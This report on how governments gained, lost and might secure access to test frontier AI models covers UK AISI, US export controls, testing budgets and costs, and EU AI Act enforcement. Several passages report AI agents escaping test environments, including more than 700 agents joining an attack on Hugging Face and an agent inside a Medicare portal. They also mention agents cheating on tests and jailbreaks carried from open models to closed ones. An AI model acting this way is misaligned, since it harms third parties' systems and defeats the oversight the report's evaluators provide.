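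The US government and UK AISI also had access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the model to the EU after negotiations and agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Most other governments had no access and relied mainly on what Anthropic and UK AISI chose to publish. Up to this point, Anthropic decided who could use the model.

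In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was on public sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the national security concern.

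This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Either way, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because it did nothing about Americans who knew the bypass and it excluded British safety testers, who are among the people most likely to help close it.

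The department restored access for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and lifted the controls on 30 June. UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 by its July test runs, though it is unclear whether it had access before the controls. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. The company hoped this would offer "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination" (Fortune, 2026), but other governments may not want a template in which one government sees every model first.

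Washington's influence extended beyond this one company. The US government had already asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but two people familiar with the arrangement told the broadcaster CNBC that it was not.

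### Seventeen days in the autumn

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although American testers were included. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. De Zoete, the institute's director, was more reassuring in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out Britain. His staff had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

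On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The request may explain what had happened with Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced that model, it mentioned "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

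A senior American official told Politico the reason was that these were American companies and the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which is consistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra only if American testers had finished with it first.

This argument has some merit. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding the vulnerabilities that need patching, and a government will naturally want its own systems patched first. But the argument is stronger against releasing a model to customers than against giving an allied laboratory access to it. American engineers can patch American systems just as fast while a British team tests the model, unless the British team leaks the model or its findings.

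The case for making Britain wait depends largely on the risk of leaks. Mint suggests that the White House may have worried about the security implications of foreign governments holding powerful models before US authorities had assessed them, though the official Politico quoted did not put it that way. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by outside evaluators are possible but unlikely. UK AISI's July incident could reasonably have made a cautious official more wary. But OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar failures at home, so the incident is a weak reason to trust American testers more than British ones.

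Reviewing models in sequence is also slow. Thirty days of American tests followed by 20 business days of British ones would take nearly two months, and a company with a launch date would be tempted to cut the second test short. According to HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the American testing centre had about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its reports. If British testers don't get to test a model, the public may not see any detailed results.

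The British government avoided a public quarrel but lobbied in private. Business Standard reports that officials played down the effect of the request. A statement stressed close work with the US government and said that no country could tackle the risks alone. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits Narayan, the AI minister, with the reversal.

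The 17 days between the two reports reflect the timing of the news coverage more than the length of the gap in testing. By 11 October, Britain had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for 40 days, and the reports of the reversal don't establish that UK AISI then received it. Neither the White House nor the companies had commented when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access had resumed in practice, at least with some developers. Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, and OpenAI says the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year. The Indian Express reports that Narayan, asked whether access would last, told reporters that a country in Britain's position had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

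His caution seems right. The June order was a legal instrument that somebody had to sign and later withdraw, and lawyers could read its terms. In September a request was enough, so Britain had no decision to appeal against, and the White House could repeat the request at any time.

### Contracts

A binding contract could replace UK AISI's voluntary arrangements. It could specify how many days of access a tester gets, which versions of the model they can test, how much notice the company must give before ending access, and what the tester may publish. It could also require the company to keep an old version available so that others can repeat the test.

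Contracts are good at managing the risk of leaks. Financial auditors routinely see confidential information, and Casper and colleagues describe how the industry protects it through confidentiality clauses, written terms for each engagement and, in the United States, common standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest. But a confidentiality clause written to protect trade secrets could also stop a public institute from disclosing embarrassing results.

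A contract with a British institute would not let Anthropic disobey an American export order. A contract might have helped against a mere request, since the company could have answered that it had already promised access to the institute. But it might also have decided that annoying the White House would be worse than breaking the promise. Chatham House advises middle powers to negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, which could help here because a company would find it harder to withdraw access from ten institutes than from one.

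### Secure rooms at the developer's offices

A developer can have testers work in a guarded room on its premises, under escort if necessary, so that the weights never leave the building. This allows the deepest kinds of inspection with a smaller risk of theft. Casper and colleagues point to one precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

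The room has two weaknesses for a foreign institute. First, the developer can watch the tests. A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without fixing the underlying fault, so testers would need to keep some of their material private even while working on the company's machines. Second, the government of the country where the room is located can bar foreign inspectors. The June order applied to foreign nationals on American soil, so it would have kept British inspectors out of a room in San Francisco as well as cutting off their connection from London. A developer could host the room abroad, but it would have to export the model's weights to do so.

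### Remote audits that keep secrets

The more ambitious proposals try to let outsiders examine a model without either side having to trust the other much. In the simplest, the developer offers a research interface through which testers run their own programs on the model's internals and get back the results but never the weights. In a variant, testers write and debug their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model and data.

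These interfaces need careful design because their results can reveal the model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few of the weights is probably harmless, but sharing the results of certain calculations on them may let someone reconstruct the rest. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. They leave open who would adjudicate when the tester is a foreign government.

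Cryptography and hardware can make some checks possible without the developer handing over its model. A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer where the tester's private questions can be run on the developer's private model, with only the agreed results coming out. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so a company could prove that it ran an agreed test on an agreed model. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* calls for methods of this general kind to check companies' commitments, along with a common testing framework for the Network of institutes.

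Secure enclaves and similar techniques are not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues judge that they must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. For example, secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Better technology would remove one argument for withholding a model, the fear that testers will leak it, but those who control access could still refuse it. The National Law Review warns that controls like the June order can cover access through automated connections as well as direct logins, so a remote audit could fall under the same ban. Most of these designs also depend on the developer to keep the machine running.

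### Testing open-weight models instead

An institute that downloads a model's weights cannot lose access to that model, because nobody can take the copy back. The institute can fine-tune the model, inspect its internal state, remove its safeguards and repeat this work two years later. No developer of a closed frontier model is known to have given outsiders this much access. An institute can learn white-box methods on open models and be ready to use them if a closed model ever becomes available for such work.

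Testers who have access only to open models see new capabilities later than those who can test closed ones. If open models trail by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured on cyber tasks, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. The gap may well have been wider in spring 2026, when the newest closed models beat that trend.

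Testing open-weight models therefore gives no warning to a country worried about closed ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. With the same lag, an open model of similar skill would have appeared between August and November, months after dozens of companies had started using Mythos Preview. The estimate comes from two models and one kind of task, so the dates are rough.

The lag between closed and open models is useful to an institute that can test both. The capabilities it measures in a closed model today are a fair guide to those of the models that anyone, including a criminal, may be able to download without filters four to seven months from now. In that time, a hospital could patch its servers, or at least begin to. When UK AISI loses access to a closed model, Britain loses some of this warning.

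An institute can also learn little from open models about a closed product's filters or its developer's conduct. Testing a downloaded Chinese model would not have revealed that an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal. Open models can help an institute find jailbreaks, though. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model's weights, then tried them on the closed models through an ordinary interface. An institute with no special access could still look for weaknesses this way and report them, provided that the method still works on current models, which have had two more years of defences since Casper and colleagues described it.

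## Staff, money and computing

A government can download an open model for free, but to test it, the government needs people who can design tests and judge the results, computers to run the tests, and a secure environment to contain an agent that misbehaves. Britain has assembled these in three years. Most other countries have a small budget or none for this work.

### What a testing team needs

Software engineers who understand machine learning do most of the daily work. They connect the model to its tools, repeat each task many times and read the records for signs of cheating. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, adds statisticians, social scientists to test how a model affects people, and lawyers to check it against legal rules.

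Engineers can't judge by themselves whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. An institute that covers biology and chemistry has to hire biologists and chemists, and one that covers hacking needs people who know how to break into networks. These skills don't transfer (a chemist can't design a cyber range), so an institute has to hire more people for each new danger it covers. A small institute therefore can't just be a scaled-down version of the British one.

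The team also needs secure networks and premises, so that agents can't reach the real internet and dangerous findings don't leak. After the accident in the July runs, UK AISI could not resume most of its evaluation work for about nine weeks. A smaller institute could have the same kind of accident and would have fewer people to fix the problem.

Institutes test closed models over a connection to the developer, which normally charges by the token. They run open models on their own or rented GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Dias estimates that medium to large models need four to eight GPUs and that very large models need dozens of the best ones. These estimates are based on MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast hardware trains and runs models, so they are only a rough guide to what safety testing needs. Google's cloud service charges from about $500 a month for the weakest GPUs to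 $64,000 a month, or about $770,000 a year, for the most powerful option in the brief.

### Published budgets

Britain's institute has far more money than the others. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its budget at about £66 million a year, against $10 million for its American counterpart. The column reports that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the new money, but if it covers the same years as the £240 million, it would raise the annual budget by half.

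The institute had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of its parent department. Dividing its £66 million budget by 100 gives £660,000, an upper limit on the average cost of a technical employee. Salaries are far lower, because the budget also pays for computing, premises and other staff.

Budget comparisons between countries are easy to get wrong. Dias lists 2025 allocations of $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British one, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. The American figure comes from a budget request to Congress and is about eight times what Mint says the institute receives. The other three come from CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a think-tank paper published in October 2024, before 2025 began.

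The Canadian figure also appears to be a five-year total. Wikiwand's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives Canada's budget as C$50 million (about $36.5 million) over five years. Canada has more than half as much money as Britain on Dias's figures, but less than a tenth as much per year.

The EU figure has a similar problem, because Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on* found no stated period for the EU's initial budget and assumed five years. The available figure for Australia, A$29.9 million, comes from the personal blog hey.paris and also has no stated period.

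| Country or body | Published sum | Date and period | Approximate annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240 million, plus £120 million (Mint; The Straits Times) | 2025; addition announced October 2026, period not given | £66 million before the addition |
| United States | $10 million (Mint) | Annual, as reported in 2026 | $10 million |
| Canada | C$50 million (Wikiwand) | Five years; institute founded November 2024 | C$10 million |
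| EU AI Office | About $51 million (Dias) | Initial budget, period not given | About $10 million, if it covers five years |
| Australia | A$29.9 million (hey.paris) | Institute announced November 2025, period not given | Unknown |
| Brazil | About $7 million (Dias) | Initial allocation for AI trust and safety generally | Unknown |
| India | About $2 million (Dias) | Initial allocation for AI trust and safety generally | Unknown |

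France and Japan had not announced budgets for their institutes when the Center for AI Policy made its comparison. A single figure for France would be hard to interpret anyway, because the bodies that make up its institute have their own payrolls.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) notes that UK AISI pays less than private companies but has still brought top technical talent into government. It calls technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them. A cluster of AI safety organisations has grown up around the institute, so researchers who join it have other places to work afterwards. A government offering the same modest pay in a city without such employers would probably find it harder to recruit.

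### What a test costs

In a hypothetical evaluation, an institute gives a model ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and allows 5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The evaluation would cost $6,000 if every token were input and $30,000 if every token were output.

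The actual cost is usually nearer the bottom of that range because an agent rereads much of its history at each step, so most of its tokens are input. If nine-tenths of the tokens are input, the bill is $8,400. Developers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which could reduce the bill further.

UK AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. At that limit, the total cost rises 20-fold, to between $120,000 and $600,000.

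If an engineer costs the institute $150,000 a year, including pension and taxes, the short version of the test costs as much as two to ten weeks of one engineer's time. The long version costs as much as employing one to four engineers for a year. The salary figure is a round number used as an example, and pay varies a great deal between countries.

Actual costs are higher because engineers need many trial runs to find good prompts and tools before the scored attempts begin. Halving the margin of error also takes about four times as many scored attempts. An institute that ran the long version on 12 models in a year would spend between $1.4 million and $7.2 million, and the upper figure is nearly the entire annual budget of Canada's institute.

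Model usage can still be a small part of the total cost. At the median costs given earlier, the two Astra models' 23 completed runs of Zero Energy would have cost about $6,700. Building the range took five months, which would cost $62,500 for one engineer on the assumption above, and the institute surely used more than one. So an institute would save much more by borrowing a good test than by getting a discount on tokens.

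Tests have become much longer. Stanford University's HELM, a broad benchmark first published in 2022, put 30 models through 42 kinds of task. Dias reports that the evaluation used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, or about 700 tokens a query. Running the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took 19,500 hours of GPU time. A single full-length attempt at The Last Ones can use about 100 million tokens, as many as 143,000 HELM queries, and about 122 such attempts would use as many as the whole of HELM.

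That comparison uses two very different tests, so it can't show how fast costs rise. The cost of a fixed task can fall. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about 40 per cent of what the older GPT-6 Astra needed. But an institute that wants to measure the best models has to keep finding harder tasks. If token use grew as fast as time horizons did on UK AISI's February estimate, an institute would need nearly six times as many tokens each year as the year before. Token prices would have to fall just as fast to keep its bill level.

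### The assurance divide

Dias uses "assurance" to cover evaluation, audit and certification, and argues that rich countries have developed all three mainly for their own needs. Dias's brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

Part of the gap is a shortage of equipment. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's GPU clusters and China has 15 per cent. All non-frontier countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 10 per cent. Dias counts China as a developing country, which makes the other developing countries look better equipped than they are. Yet India and Brazil have the most ChatGPT users after the United States, with 16 and 5.8 per cent of the site's visitors.

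Existing tests also fit local conditions badly. BBQ, a common test of bias, covers race, gender, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste. Before the first experiment, researchers who adapted it for India had to rewrite the questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new scores, work that cheaper computers would have done little to speed up.

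Some obstacles are legal. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, keeps data on local devices and uses blockchain cryptography so that its safety tests comply with data protection laws. Dias argues that anonymising the data could protect people just as well at much lower cost. If so, changing the law would help AICE more than a grant would.

The brief proposes five strategies, and they vary in how well they deal with the obstacles it describes.

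Its first proposal, a national assessment of which AI risks matter most, is a good one because countries have different concerns. Southeast Asian governments worry about fraud and Pacific island states about the environmental effects of AI, so neither group needs to begin by copying a British cyber range. The assessment can start from existing lists, such as a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of more than 1,600 risks. A government can use the assessment to decide what to test, but it still needs people to do the testing.

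The second strategy is to choose methods that suit the country's resources. Where technical tests are too difficult, Dias suggests starting by examining how organisations manage their AI systems. This takes less time and computing, and it would work for a local bank or hospital. It is much less useful for frontier models, because the organisation whose practices matter most is usually in California. Dias also observes that developing countries have few AI developers to inspect.

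The third strategy, building capacity, deals most directly with the shortage of skills and equipment. But most of the money would come from outside, through development banks, foreign governments, companies and a Global Fund for AI that the United Nations is still setting up. The brief names brain drain as an obstacle, since skilled people leave for better pay abroad. It recommends university courses and free online training, which would produce more evaluators but also more people whom foreign companies want to hire. The recommendations don't cover pay or how to keep staff.

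Fourth, countries should set criteria for assurance through laws, voluntary norms or technical standards. Most developing countries have no AI law that requires testing, so local companies have little reason to pay for it. Such a law would create demand for testing, but Dias warns that a country dependent on foreign aid could not withstand tariff threats like those the EU's AI Act provoked. Voluntary norms are safer diplomatically but create less demand.

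The fifth strategy, international cooperation, could reduce that danger, because countries that act together are harder to punish. Southeast Asia already has a regional guide to AI governance and SEA-HELM, a benchmark covering several of the region's languages. The other examples are less substantial. Dias suggests a UN industrial agency as a "potential forum" for cooperation among developing countries and, for the BRICS group of emerging economies, a joint statement.

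The brief also treats a lack of political will as an obstacle, but accepts that hunger and ethnic violence naturally take precedence in the poorest countries. A government there may be right to put food before AI testing. For such a country, the useful question is how much evaluation it can get from others.

### Ways to close the gap

Specialising in one risk costs the least. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, wanted to test models for hate speech and sexual crimes in Hindi. It brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and people from affected communities, who wrote or adapted about 1,000 prompts. At HELM's average of 700 tokens a query, running all the prompts ten times on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost between $28 and $140. Nearly all the expense is people's time, and their knowledge is scarce in San Francisco and London.

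A specialised institute depends on others for everything outside its subject. An Indian body that understood caste bias well would have to trust others' findings on whether a model could attack the power grid. That is reasonable as long as others publish their results, but Britain lost access to some models in the autumn and the American centre had stopped publishing its reports.

Even rich countries specialise, and Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how specialising can make them more dependent on developers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in "government funding and company commitments". According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*, £200 million of this is credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for use of their own models. The lab will use AI to detect and track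 biological threats, so it won't be spending the credits on evaluating the donors' products. An institute that accepted similar credits for safety tests would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was testing, both for access to their models and for the credits to run them.

Regional institutes let governments share fixed costs. Ten governments paying about $730,000 a year each could match the budget of Canada's institute. In a submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI argues for a continental body. It describes African initiatives that start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, leaving the next one to start from nothing again. A common institution could pool funds and keep its staff from one project to the next.

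The members of a continental institute would depend on each other to keep paying and on the host country to let it work freely. They would also have to agree on what to test first. Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, by an estimate Dias cites, so the institute could still seem remote to many of the people it served. The Observatory would rather strengthen existing bodies than create new ones where possible. That would avoid some start-up costs, but organisations set up for development policy would still have to hire engineers.

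In a secondment, an experienced evaluator works temporarily at another institute and trains its staff. This is probably the quickest way to pass on unwritten skills, such as telling from a log that an agent has cheated. But the host depends on the lender's choice of person and subject, and the skill may be lost when the visitor leaves if local staff haven't had time to learn it. Sending local staff abroad instead avoids part of this problem, but foreign employers may recruit them. Either way, few experienced evaluators are free to teach. UK AISI can't lend many of its 100 or so specialists while testing new models itself, and CSIS warns that international collaboration takes staff time and possibly money from every partner.

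Free tools have the fewest conditions attached. Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Project Moonshot automate much of the routine work of a test, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a catalogue of others. Anyone with a copy of an open-source program can keep using it if its makers abandon it, although keeping it up to date takes engineers. Anthropic makes another free tool, Petri, which an institute might want to use to test Anthropic's own models. Evaluators can inspect the code, but they should be wary of looking only for what a developer thinks is important. They also still have to pay for tokens and GPUs.

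Philanthropic grants can pay for those and for salaries. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals on how middle powers could help make AI development safe. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and proposals are due by 23 October. It lists independent third-party evaluation as one role these countries could play, alongside work on supply chains and on verifying agreements.

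The whole fund is about as large as the American institute's annual budget. On the earlier assumption about pay, a $2 million grant would pay five engineers for two years and leave $500,000 for everything else. That $500,000 would cover many runs of the short version of the test, but possibly not one run of the long version.

A team that relied on such grants would depend on the funder's priorities and would have to find another grant when the first ran out. Astralis expects that AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, and a funder with that view may prefer work on extreme risks to a study of medical errors in Swahili. Its examples of middle powers include Britain, France, Japan and Singapore but no African, Latin American or South Asian country. Astralis leaves the list open to others, but the countries with the smallest testing budgets are not its main focus.

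## Legal powers and conditions on market access

Institutes can quickly lose access to models if they test by permission, or their budgets if they rely on grants. A legal right to examine models would be harder to take away, and the European Union has gone furthest in creating one. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model, choose who tests it, and remove it from the European market. By early December, its only known use of these powers was to ask questions.

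### From a question to a fine

The powers come from the AI Act, which became law in 2024 and covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations, if the model can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has heavier duties. The Commission is reviewing this second threshold. It is a tenth of the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier, so it can also cover models that are behind the best American ones.

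The heavier duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, require developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods and attack them to look for weaknesses. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that developers have until 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

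| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers | Several, from August |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Required measures | Article 93 | Tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | Article 93 | Have the developer limit sales, withdraw the model or recall it | None |
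| Fine | Article 101 | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission usually starts with informal talks, which its guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "a first tool of choice". If they fail, it can send a formal request under Article 91 of the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

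The Commission's AI Office can then evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It must first consult a board of national representatives, though the article gives the board no veto. The Office can test a model when the developer's answers do not establish whether it is obeying the law. To investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists, the Office can also test a model without first questioning the developer.

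The Commission added the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. This access can match what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. These powers allow more access than any outside evaluator of a closed model was known to have received by January 2026.

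The Commission can pick outside experts from its scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they share owners or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't ban such ties. A ban would exclude much of the available talent, since the few groups with experience testing frontier models mostly got it by working with developers.

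Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

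The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is both an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power would not obviously cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

Under *Article 101*, a developer risks a fine for refusing access, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can use no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

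A developer has to test a systemic-risk model before putting it on the market and tell the Commission that it is building one, but it can launch the model without the Commission having approved or tested it.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The first formal requests went out in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 24th seems more likely, because it was a Monday and the 29th was a Saturday.

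One set of questions, sent to companies the Commission has not named, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the August requests also reached Chinese companies, but describes all 30 replies as about safety and security. According to Mondaq's more detailed account, most of this first wave was about copyright and transparency.

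On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

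A legal duty to report gives the EU more than Australia had in the Medicare case, but a developer can't report something it has missed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the other questions, including how the companies have changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but Virkkunen described information requests as the first action and said an investigation could come later.

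According to the same article, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so it would not apply to a prototype that misbehaves in a laboratory test. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

The text partly supports each side. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which helps the Commission. But the duty falls on "providers", and a developer usually becomes one by putting a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also becomes a provider by building the model into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for harmless internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The courts would have to decide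 whether an internal test counts as putting a system into service.

The Commission may also have too few staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. The unit can appoint experts to supplement its staff, but the Commission still has to decide what to ask for, check the experts' work and defend the result against a large company's lawyers.

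### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail on outside testing is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements, or show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule that signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. These evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They get "adequate access", which can include the model's internal activity, gradients, the probabilities it assigns to words, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

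The rule has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Both exceptions are sensible but open to abuse. Scarce evaluators should not have to spend a month on a trivial update, but it is hard to know that a new version is comparably safe without testing it, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. A developer that offers evaluators four days of access and a restrictive contract may well find no suitable ones, so the Commission would have to look at the offer as well as the result to decide whether the developer made a reasonable effort.

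Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. That goes further than the text, which accepts either internal or independent external testing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024), a law firm's guide. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

Signatories have more commitments to meet, but much of the evidence that they meet them comes from the companies themselves. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results. Uuk reports that their letter also called on the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its full range of powers.

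### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Other governments have written a great deal about general-purpose AI, but very little of it binds developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the law and policy of 19 countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Their sample includes Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

Five researchers read the original legal texts and separately recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They also asked outside experts on each jurisdiction whether they had missed anything.

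Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects. Eleven cover all four, but just five have more than one provision on each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law.

None of the 17 sampled countries outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. France and Germany, which are also in the sample, fall under the AI Act. Where binding rules exist in the 17 countries, they mostly apply to businesses that use AI, public buyers, online platforms and companies that already had a regulator. Most prohibitions cover how a system is used rather than what it can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

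The study also found that almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings. UK AISI, for example, has no such power.

Counting provisions gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a power to ban a model. The researchers chose countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages describe only this sample. The study also left out defence and national security, where governments might have unpublished powers. But powers kept secret would be a poor basis for a public testing regime, and the finding of no evaluation duties for developers doesn't depend on how provisions are counted.

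### Selling access to many markets at once

A country with a small market has little bargaining power by itself. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries act together. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others would agree on common safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. A developer would have to meet these requirements to sell in any of their markets. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

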